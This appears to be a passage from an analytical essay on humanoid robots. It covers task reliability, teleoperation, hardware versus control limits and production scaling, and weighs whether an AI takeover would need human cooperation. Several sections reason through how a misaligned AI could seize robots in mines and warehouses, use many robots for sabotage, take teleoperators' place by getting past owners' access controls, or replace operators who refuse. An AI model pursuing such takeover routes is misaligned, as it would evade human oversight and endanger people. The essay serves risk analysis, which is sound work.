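| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.6% |

A robot that fails one step in 20 but corrects four out of five mistakes completes as many steps as one that fails one step in 100 and never recovers. Teaching a robot to notice that it has dropped a screw may be easier than teaching it never to drop one. *RoCo Challenge at AAAI 2026* (2026) reports that the winners of an assembly competition at a major AI conference took this approach. They started from the π0.5 model and trained it to handle slight misalignments and repeated failed attempts, instead of relying only on successful demonstrations.

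Recovery has limits that the formula leaves out. The robot has to notice that something went wrong, but a cable that is almost in its socket can look fully connected. Repeated attempts are often not independent, since a robot that misjudges where a glass door is will probably misjudge it again. Some errors also can't be undone. Epoch AI gives the example of cooking, since a robot can't uncook pasta. In a chemical plant or on a high-voltage line, a mistake could also destroy the robot.

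By the same arithmetic, a poor result could quickly become a good one. If each of Figure's household tasks had 20 steps, a number chosen only for illustration, completing 9% of the tasks would correspond to 89% success per step, and completing 56% to about 97%. Raising success per step to 99.5% would raise task completion to 90%. So a robot that fails nearly half the time may not be decades from usefulness. But each further reduction in errors could be harder than the last, because the remaining failures tend to be the unusual ones.

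### What an AI could take over without people nearby

An AI that gained control of the robots now in service could drive trucks around a mine, inspect underwater pipes, move goods through a mapped warehouse and pick most of the items. It could also keep loading the same part into the same machine, at least until something jammed or the parts ran out. In those places, premise 2, that an AI needs people who cooperate, is already partly false. People still charge and repair the robots, but they no longer carry out each movement, so they could not stop the work just by refusing to lift things.

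The AI could not do most repair, construction or assembly with those robots. Such work consists largely of long sequences of steps in places nobody has prepared, and robots are worst at long sequences and unprepared places. A person who replaces a pump has to reach it, free a rusted bolt, notice that the new gasket is the wrong size and find another. A robot might manage any one of these steps after enough practice, but nothing published suggests that it could do the whole job at a site it had never seen.

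Low reliability protects people less against sabotage than against an AI that tries to replace them, because a replacement would have to keep things like power stations running every day, while a saboteur may need to succeed only once. If one robot has a 36% chance of completing a harmful 20-step task, ten robots trying independently have almost a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. Their failures would probably not be independent, and people might notice the first broken robot and stop the others. Even so, robots that fail too often to be useful workers can still do serious damage.

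Keeping its own computers running would be one of the harder jobs for the AI. Someone has to open the servers, replace failed parts and reconnect cables, often in tight spaces where it is hard to see. This work is similar to the PC wiring task that Epoch AI said no robot had attempted in full. An AI with today's robots could move a pallet of new servers across a warehouse, but it would still need people to install them.

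## Remote operation, and whether control or hardware holds robots back

A robot that can't plug in a cable may have hands too crude for the job, or it may have adequate hands and a model that uses them badly. In their debate about which is the bigger problem for humanoids, Cotra leaned towards the model, while Lee stressed hands, energy use and repairs. If Cotra is right, a software update could suddenly ease the physical bottleneck, without the wait for better hands to be manufactured.

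Having a person operate a robot remotely is one way to test whether control or hardware holds it back. If the person can do a task through the robot, its hardware is good enough for that task and only its control falls short.

### How a person drives a robot

The operator first needs a view of the scene. NEO, a humanoid home robot made by 1X, has two wide-angle cameras in its head, and the operator sees through them with a virtual-reality headset. For work at a table, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, placed cameras in front of a pair of robot arms, on both sides and on each wrist.

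The software then has to turn the operator's movements into the robot's. With leader arms, the operator moves a pair of lightweight arms built with the same joints as the robot's, and each robot joint copies the angle of its counterpart. With a headset and hand controllers there are no matching joints to copy. The software tracks the position and tilt of the operator's hand, x, and looks for joint angles q that would put the gripper in the same place:

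$$f(q) = x$$

Here f calculates the gripper's position and tilt from the joint angles. Position and tilt take six numbers to describe, so an arm with seven joints can usually produce the same six with many different sets of joint angles. The software has to choose one set, such as the one closest to the arm's current pose. Fingers are harder to match because many robot hands have fewer fingers than human hands or bend them differently.

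The robot also responds late. *A Continuous Teleoperation Subspace with Empirical and Algorithmic Mapping Algorithms* (2019) describes two systems that let people wearing a sensor glove control robot hands unlike their own. The system for picking up and placing objects had a delay of about 735 milliseconds, mostly because of the robot's built-in software. The system for turning objects within the hand had a delay of 85 milliseconds. An operator's hand moving at 20 centimetres a second travels almost 15 centimetres before the slower robot starts to follow. People cope with long delays by making a small movement, waiting to see the result and moving again. Distance itself adds fairly little delay, since light covers 10,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 50 milliseconds.

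Most operators also can't feel what the robot touches. Haptic feedback, which passes some of the force or contact back to the operator's hand, can help. *Accelerating Interactive Human-like Manipulation Learning with GPU-based Simulation and High-quality Demonstrations* (2022) reports a small experiment in which six first-time operators finished every task faster with haptic feedback. *SwapBot* (2026) displays touch readings on a screen instead. Twelve people, from beginners to experts, generally worked faster and succeeded more often with it than with an ordinary teleoperation tool, and they found the work less demanding.

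### Operators in homes and factories

Wall Street Journal reporter Joanna Stern tried NEO in October 2025, and a person in a headset controlled everything it did. DroneXL (2025) reports that NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to load a few glasses and dishes into a dishwasher. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes Stern as saying that the robot took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over as it closed the dishwasher.

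1X sells this human help as a feature of its NEO robot. It promises buyers basic autonomy at first, plus scheduled sessions in which an employee guides the robot through tasks it doesn't know. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the owner has to arrange each session and give the operator access, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. Each session also produces training data. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that NEO probably can't do a task longer than 30 seconds alone. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expects it to do most tasks by itself in 2026, though not very well at first.

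Tesla has been less open about its operators. In October 2024, its Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted to guests at a company event while people remotely controlled part of what they did. SMARTmania notes that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, didn't mention this on stage. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* describes a later Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected. Such demonstrations are poor evidence about a robot's AI, but pouring a drink under remote control still shows that the robot's arms and hands are capable of it.

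Some factories are starting to have people operate robots temporarily, until AI can take over. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) says its humanoid, AIR, begins every job under a person's control, so it is useful from the first shift. The company's AI learns from recordings of that work and typically takes over within a month, while the operator stays available for anything it hasn't seen before. The announcement doesn't include figures on how often the operator then has to step in.

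Companies seldom publish that number, although it largely determines how many people a fleet needs. Suppose a robot works alone for a time T between calls for help, and each call takes an operator a time H. One operator can then look after at most

$$N = \frac{T + H}{H}$$

robots. A person who steers a robot continuously can manage only one. The figures Xiaomi has claimed for its car factory imply about one failure an hour, so if an operator could fix each failure remotely in five minutes, the limit would be 13 robots. The practical number would be lower because some calls would come at the same time. If a household robot needed five minutes of help after every five minutes alone, one operator could look after only two.

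### Using hands and using a robot

Zhou and colleagues compared people using their bare hands with people controlling robot arms, running each of ten tasks 40 times with each method. The tasks included folding a towel, taking the cap off a pen, pouring water without spilling it and scooping salt with a spoon. The sum of the average times for the ten tasks gives a rough measure of each method's speed, though the averages include only successful attempts.

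| Method | Time for all ten tasks | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 137 seconds | 397 of 400 |
| Leader arms with learned assistance | 844 seconds | 394 of 400 |
| Leader arms with force feedback | 990 seconds | 360 of 400 |
| Leader arms alone | 1,090 seconds | 328 of 400 |
| Virtual reality | 1,465 seconds | 309 of 400 |

Even with the worst method, people completed each of the ten tasks in most attempts, so the robot's arms and hands were capable of all ten. Force feedback seems to have prevented some failures, which suggests that missing touch was part of the problem. Learned assistance prevented most of the rest, without any improvement to the robot's own hands. A program trained on recordings of good and bad attempts detected movements that were likely to fail and made the leader arms push back against them. The researchers were testing their own invention, but the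 comparison still suggests that control was the main thing missing.

The robot was slow with every method. At the speed of the virtual-reality system, a robot running for 20 hours would do less than two hours of a person's work. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), which tested instruments for eye surgery, participants took a median of 111 seconds through the remote system on their fourth attempt, against 37 by hand. The instrument's path was about a quarter shorter remotely than by hand, but participants moved it at a quarter of the speed and in 3.5 times as many separate movements. The difference in time narrowed by about 27 seconds with each attempt, so some of it came from inexperience.

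Some of the slowness can come from the machine. *Re-expression of manual expertise through semi-automatic control of a teleoperated system* (2024) found that people succeeded about as often through a robot as by hand but took much longer, which it attributed to the conventional industrial robot used. Robots can be faster without an operator. Dyna Robotics' DYNA-1 folded napkins at roughly 60% of human speed, so a robot's pace under remote control is probably a poor guide to its pace under a good model.

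A robot can fail this test even if its hardware is adequate. It may have touch sensors whose readings never reach the human operator but could be used directly by an AI. An AI could also avoid the delay of sending pictures and commands back and forth, and it could control ten fingers separately, which is hard for a person with two hand controllers.

A remote operator's success is also weaker evidence of adequate hardware than it seems, because people make up for poor sensing with what they know about the world. An operator who can't feel a glass can guess from its shape and shine how hard to grip it, and can stop at the first sign of slipping. The success shows only that the hardware is good enough for a controller that can guess equally well. Better sensors would make the job easier for a less capable controller.

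### Brooks's case about touch

Brooks, a roboticist who has spent decades building humanoids, makes the strongest argument that hardware is the obstacle. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies such as Figure and Tesla will not get human dexterity by training models on videos of people's hands. He has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it bothers making them when humanoids are coming.

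Brooks accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but argues that in each case engineers had first found a good way to prepare the data. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and separate it into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, a design inspired by research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models begin by breaking text into tokens. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back what a hand feels.

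Brooks then argues that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch in its hairless skin, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. He describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long.

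A video of someone lighting a match doesn't show what the fingers felt. Recordings of operators are not much better, according to the roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes. Operators feel no force at the wrist and can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, and Holson guesses that their movements are accurate only to between one and three centimetres. Brooks also suspects that the models learn the wrong kind of thing, because they go straight from sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

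The woman in the match videos did light the match without feeling in her fingertips, though, which suggests that a controller as good as a person can manage with much less touch than people have. The videos don't show that sight alone is enough, because she could still sense forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

One reader replied to Brooks's essay that a person who loses a sense struggles because she learned to rely on it, whereas an algorithm could learn the same task from the start with other inputs, such as infrared, ultrasound or motion sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, mentioned a similar argument about self-driving cars, which use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Brooks told the reader that he had nothing against such solutions and objected only to relying on ordinary cameras alone, which is a much narrower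 claim than his title suggests.

Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds a job. Brooks replied that she could not reach into a bag and find the right object without looking, as factory workers often have to do. A third reader compared touch with language, which machines learned to use well without the experience of the world that sceptics had thought they would need. Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him. But the third reader added that the Internet supplied the text, and that nothing like it exists for dexterity. Dyna Robotics is trying to fill that gap with a million hours of video, but the video includes no touch data.

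Robot makers have also been adding touch sensors. The Figure 03 humanoid has them in its fingertips, and 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, describes new hands for NEO that can move in 25 independent ways, compared with 27 for a human hand. Their sensors detect pressure, sideways force and the start of a slip, so NEO can switch from pinching a grape to supporting it from below. But according to the article, engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in the demonstration. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, concludes that the hands still need reliable autonomy before NEO can do everyday chores. If 1X's description of the hands is accurate, control now holds them back more than hardware does.

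### What a simple gripper can do

Holson, who works with Brooks, had also published a set of household challenges for humanoids in September 2025. He chose tasks he thought current methods couldn't handle, and IEEE Spectrum printed his reasons. Spraying window cleaner would require a strong finger that moves independently of the others. Using a key would require turning it in the hand, then pushing it into the lock with carefully controlled force. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that he had thought home robots were 15 years away.

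Physical Intelligence took on the challenges within about three months, using robots with simple two-fingered grippers. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes robots that spread peanut butter, cleaned a greasy pan, turned a sock inside out and used a key, mostly after less than nine hours of training data per task. The robots succeeded about half the time. When the company gave the same training to an ordinary vision-language model that had not previously learned from robot recordings, it never succeeded, so the difference came from better control alone.

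Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints a comment in which Holson admitted he had been wrong to think these tasks needed force feedback, many-fingered hands or a robot that could safely get wet. The model's success is a stronger result than a person's success by remote control, because the model could not draw on a person's knowledge while it worked.

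The robot's hardware made two of Holson's hardest tasks impossible, and a better model would not have helped. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a dress shirt's sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules did not allow. But a narrower gripper is a modest change, and the company said it should make one in its next version.

Lee suggested another way to work around robots' poor hands. If robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs, and he thought such robots could still do most tasks. This would help more in a new factory than in an old waterworks, where someone would first have to replace the knobs. People would also have to choose to make these changes, at least until robots could do the rebuilding themselves.

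Brooks could rightly say that success on a few practised tasks is far from human dexterity. But an expert had picked these tasks because he thought they needed better hands, and the robots did them. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence conclude more generally in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that intelligence, rather than hardware, has held robotics back. Their company sells the intelligence, so this view is to be expected from them, but the evidence mostly supports it for short indoor tasks.

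### Batteries, falls and repairs

None of these tests lasted long enough to wear a robot out. A remote operator can prove in five minutes that a robot hand can turn a key, but not that the hand will survive a year of doing it.

Batteries are becoming less of a problem for robots that work near a charger. NEO runs for about four hours and plugs itself in. According to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, the company's new humanoid works for 90 minutes and recharges in nine. It could therefore work almost 22 hours a day, compared with 16 for its predecessor, which needed an hour of charging for every two hours of work. Battery life would be a bigger problem for a robot sent to repair a power line in the countryside.

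Falls are more serious. Brooks explains that today's humanoids balance by using powerful motors to correct each stumble, and that a robot that falls anyway can hit someone with its fast-moving metal legs. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies both its weight and the energy to be absorbed by about eight. He advises staying at least three metres from any full-size walking robot. Agility says Digit 5 can work close to people because it detects them and moves away, stops or sits down. Embodied AI avoided most of the problem by giving AIR wheels.

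Much of this concerns the safety of bystanders, which limits robots because employers and regulators care about it. A misaligned AI might not care about bystanders, but it would still have to worry about robots damaging themselves, particularly if nobody was there to pick them up.

Wear may be the hardest hardware problem to solve. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial use, which is why factories still rely on two-fingered grippers and suction cups. Lee worries about a robot having to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for its robots, but that total doesn't show how often they broke down.

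Frequent breakdowns would matter less if robots could repair one another. Suppose a robot works for 150 hours before it fails, and another robot needs 15 hours to fix it. The fleet would spend a tenth of its working time on repairs, which it could sustain as long as it had spare parts. If robots failed every 15 hours, they would have no time for anything else. But replacing a worn motor inside an elbow means undoing small screws and reconnecting cables in a tight space, which is the kind of work robots do worst. For now, people have to do the repairs, so poor control makes poor durability a bigger problem.

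### Bodies on a network

Remote operation is evidence that robots still depend on people. NEO doesn't finish an unfamiliar chore if its operator takes off the headset, and the Tesla robot that apparently lost its operator fell over. Premise 2 of the embodiment objection, that an AI can act only through people who cooperate, is true for these robots whenever a job is beyond their own software.

But the same equipment lets any controller that can connect to a robot operate it. The operator's movements arrive as a stream of numbers, and the motors respond the same way whether a person or a program produced them. NEO's owner can steer it with a headset from anywhere in the world. An AI that took the operator's place would need no new hardware, though it would have to get past the owner's access controls and react much faster than a large language model can.

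Teleoperation could therefore put robots into homes and workplaces before AI can run them. The Robot Report suggests selling NEO as a way for people to work remotely, with operators controlling fleets of humanoids in homes, hotels and care homes from miles away. If that business succeeds and AI control later improves, the robots would already be built. The operators would also have recorded years of movements that could be used to train a model to do their work.

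Until then the operators are a safeguard, because they can see what a robot is doing and refuse to continue. This safeguard weakens as each operator looks after more robots and watches each one less. Operators also see only what the cameras show and may not know who wants the work done. Lee argued that an AI would need people in many places, such as at a particular mine in Chile. With remote operation, the robot would still have to be at the mine, but its operator could be in any country. If one operator refused, the AI could look for another.

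## How many robots are built and how fast output can grow

A better model could make existing robots more useful, but it couldn't increase their number. An AI that operated without human workers would need a very large fleet of robots, and factories would have to build every one.

### Counting humanoids

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, cites a count for 2025 of just over 13,000 from the research firm Omdia. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate about 16,000. IDC, another research firm, puts the number at about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026).

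The firms may be counting different things. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives Tesla nearly 5% of installations, or about 800 robots. Omdia's breakdown, in Robotics & Automation News (2026), gives Tesla 1% of shipments, or about 130. A robot that Tesla keeps for its own use could count as an installation but not a shipment, which may explain part of the gap.

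The word "humanoid" is also used loosely. According to Humanoid Guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs*, the research firm Smart Analytics Global includes compact and wheeled models, as well as full-size robots with legs, in its count for AgiBot, the largest maker. By IDC's count, only 1,300 of the 5,200 robots AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size.

Smart Analytics Global estimates that 19,100 humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. Most of the difference is in the figures for the two biggest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, whose combined total is about 2,400 higher in Counterpoint's count. Forbes notes that both research firms rank the same five companies in the same order.

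Chinese industry bodies claim far higher shipments for the first half of 2026 than research firms do. One alliance says Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000 humanoid robots, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and a committee cited in Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) puts the number above 40,000. These bodies exist to promote the industry, so the research firms' lower totals are probably safer to use. Even those totals are nearly four times as high as a year earlier. By the end of September, Counterpoint's count for 2026 had passed 38,000, according to IT之家's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

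### What buyers use them for

Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint disagree more seriously about what the robots are used for. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial applications at more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. Counterpoint puts entertainment, performance, data production and research at more than 60% combined, with service and guidance jobs such as greeting visitors at about 19%, manufacturing at 13% and logistics at 5%.

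The firms' different totals can't explain this. Seventy per cent of 19,100 is over 13,000 robots, but Counterpoint's figures leave at most about 9,000 for everything outside entertainment, data and research. The firms must therefore disagree about whether at least 4,000 robots are industrial or commercial.

The most likely explanation is the word "commercial". A theme park that rents a dancing robot is a commercial customer but uses the robot for entertainment, and Counterpoint says one AgiBot model is widely used in China's rental market for performances. Similarly, a company that buys robots to record training data could count as an industrial customer. This is only a guess, and it doesn't fit perfectly, because TechRepublic, in reporting the Smart Analytics Global figures, contrasts industrial and commercial customers with research, education and performance.

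Counterpoint's breakdown is more useful here because it separates out factories and warehouses, which together took 18% of shipments, or roughly 4,000 robots in six months. Even these robots may not have been doing much work. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint told IT之家 that factory and warehouse deployments were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter, and that most of the growth came from places like theme parks, shops and reception desks.

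### Money, factories and orders

Investors are valuing humanoid robot companies on robots that have not been built yet. IDC put worldwide revenue from humanoids in 2025 at about $440 million. Figure announced that September that investors had valued it at $39 billion, almost 90 times the industry's sales that year, though Omdia puts its share of shipments at only 2%. Unitree expected to raise about 6.1 billion yuan ($904 million) by listing its shares in Shanghai. It already makes a profit, which was 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

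More money is coming. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) counts 46 robotics-related companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* reports that Samsung is investing 19 trillion won, about $14 billion, in a new robotics division. But Chan notes that the Chinese government warned of a bubble in 2025.

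Tesla has the most ambitious factory. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors on 21 October 2026 that Tesla had started "early production" of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California. Most of a line that could make a million robots a year is in place. Musk thought it would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate and expected the first customer deliveries in 2027, though his earlier dates for Optimus have slipped. *400 ezer új kolléga érkezik a Toyotához, egyikük sem kér fizetést* (Világgazdaság, 2026) reports that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, may build up to 30,000 of its Atlas humanoids in 2028.

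Customers' announced plans are much smaller. The British company Humanoid estimates that it will put 1,000 to 2,000 robots into the factories of the German supplier Schaeffler by 2032 (Reuters, *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*). The warehouse operator GXO may take up to 1,000 from Apptronik over four years, but only if trials that begin in 2027 succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026.

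La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that most of the about 400,000 robots Toyota plans to add from 2028 would be conventional industrial machines, and that Toyota has not approved a budget. Világgazdaság reports that seven humanoids work in Toyota's Canadian plant.

Humanoid has also agreed to buy actuators from Schaeffler and expects the five-year deal to cover at least a million. At 20 to 40 per robot, that would be enough for 25,000 to 50,000 robots, far more than it has announced customers for. So supply is running ahead of demand at several companies. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), but Counterpoint's figures imply only about 14,000 in the first nine months.

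### How fast output is growing

Denain and Rivière estimated 2025 output and the recent doubling time for five types of robot. The last column below gives the yearly growth factor, which is 2^(12/T) for a doubling time of T months.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4 times |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 times |
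| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 times |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 times |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 times |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, the world would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière advise against relying on this figure. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easy compared with growing from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity and will not need millions. The forecast is also extremely sensitive to the doubling time. If output doubled every nine months instead, it would be about 4 million in 2031.

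The trend is still some evidence of how fast output can grow, because makers have hardly begun to automate their production lines. Growth in the first half of 2026 also stayed close to the six-month doubling time. But the research firms expect growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global forecasts about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, a doubling time of about 16 months.

Such forecasts can be too low as well as too high. In 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* predicted 38,000 shipments for 2030, but Counterpoint counted more than that in nine months of 2026. The bank Morgan Stanley began 2026 with a forecast of 14,000 shipments from China, then raised it to 28,000 and later to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

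### What happens when demand jumps

None of these trends covers the case that matters most for the embodiment objection, in which robots become able to do most manual jobs and demand for them suddenly surges. To estimate how factories would respond, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand, mostly from wars, and compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after each surge.

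| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
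| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

The range chosen for the most comparable cases, 1.4 to 2.2, excludes synthetic rubber, an industry that started from almost nothing. It also excludes drones, which are the closest thing to a robot on the list and whose production sped up least.

Denain and Rivière then imagine such a jump at the end of 2027. They assume that by then output has reached 200,000 humanoids a year and its doubling time has lengthened to nine months, so output multiplies by 2.5 each year. Multiplying that rate by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5 to 5.5 times a year, which over three years multiplies output by about 44 to 170. Output would then be 9 to 34 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

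Wartime production could overstate or understate how fast robot output can grow. A government at war can order a car company to build tanks, and no government has a reason to do that for robots yet. But a machine that could replace a large share of manual labour might be worth much more to its buyers than any product in the table.

### Factories and gears

Historical growth rates can't show whether anyone could actually make the robots, so Denain and Rivière also looked at what a robot factory needs.

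A new factory would take months or years to produce its first robots. Tesla began trial production of cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. The slower pace in the West matters less because Chinese companies already supply over 97% of humanoids.

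One estimate of the factory space the world would need starts from Agility Robotics' plant in the United States, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Assuming the plant reaches 60% of its target, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, equivalent to 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, with 40,000 builders and 40,000 to 120,000 staff. But the plant currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. The estimate is plausible mainly because car factories produce a similar number of vehicles per square foot.

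Parts are a tighter limit. If the world makes Sᵢ of part i each year and each robot needs nᵢ of them, then the most robots anyone can build is

$$N_{\max} = \min_i \frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint. They turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slower, stronger motion, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. A typical humanoid needs six for joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the hips, so that is enough for at most 500,000 robots a year. The limit is the same for cycloidal reducers, often used in elbows, because about 2 million are made a year and each robot needs four.

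| Part | Humanoids a year from present output |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for tight spaces such as wrists | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These ceilings assume that robot makers get the world's entire supply of parts, so the real limits are lower. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring don't limit production, because the world already makes them in huge quantities.

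A ceiling of 500,000 robots is still about 30 times the 2025 output. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach that ceiling in 2028. Tesla's line would reach it alone, because a million robots with six planetary reducers each would need twice as many reducers as the whole world makes.

More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think the spread of such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. Physical Intelligence's success with two-fingered grippers matters for manufacturing too, because tasks that a better model can do with a simple gripper don't require dozens of tiny gears.

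Suppliers can also make more reducers. The gears must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, which is demanding but far easier than making computer chips. Chinese firms are already expanding and cutting prices. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times if demand does jump.

When Denain and Rivière consider factories and gears together, their estimates are lower than those from the wartime comparison. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, much of 2028 would be spent building capacity. They think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if the gear makers expand aggressively and the factories open on time. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Even the lower range would also require more torque sensors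 and encoders, because current output is enough for only 1.25 million robots, though they suspect that public data understate production of these parts.

Their estimates are higher for simpler machines. Their central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million a year, and they estimate that 100 to 200 million drones could be built without hitting any especially hard limit. These figures assume that people run the expansion. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

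### A billion robots a year

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concludes that the world might want a billion humanoid robots a year. He starts from the pattern that, in many industries, prices fall by about 20% each time total production doubles. If humanoids followed this pattern, a thousandfold increase in total production, or about ten doublings, would cut the price of one from about $100,000 to $10,000. At that price, a robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour before repairs and electricity.

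He then estimates whether it could make them. The world builds about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If car factories switched to robots and produced half the weight they do now, they could be making about 840 million robots a year, which he rounds to a billion, perhaps in under five years.

Todd and the Epoch study agree that demand for robots could be enormous and that car factories could help make them. They differ mainly on what limits output. Todd assumes a kilogram of robot is about twice as hard to make as a kilogram of car. But a humanoid is mostly joints, and a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. Car factories don't have spare machinery to make these. One of Todd's readers similarly argued that shortages of parts stop production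 more often than shortages of factory space, and that surgical robots are a better comparison than cars. The reader thought it would take 20 years.

Todd also allows five years instead of three, but the extra time explains little of the gap. If output reached 10 million a year three years after the jump in demand, it would have to grow tenfold in each of the next two years to reach a billion. That is more than twice as fast as any product in the wartime table grew.

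Todd offers the billion as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know about manufacturing to correct it. He says some part, such as a sensor, might turn out to be the bottleneck. He calculates that if the car factories could not be converted, output that doubled every year would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion. He also guesses that a superintelligent AI could speed things up by two to ten times. Neither his billion nor Epoch's range includes that help, so both could be too low if AI is managing the factories by then. As an estimate of what people could build without it, though, Epoch's range is much more convincing, because Epoch counts the parts.

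### Shipments and useful work

Shipment figures count robots that were built and found a taker, whether or not they work. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Chan that most humanoids are still "performative rather than functional". Chan also describes a cleaning service in Beijing whose robot sorts shoes and folds clothes but comes with a human cleaner, so it counts as a shipment without eliminating anyone's job.

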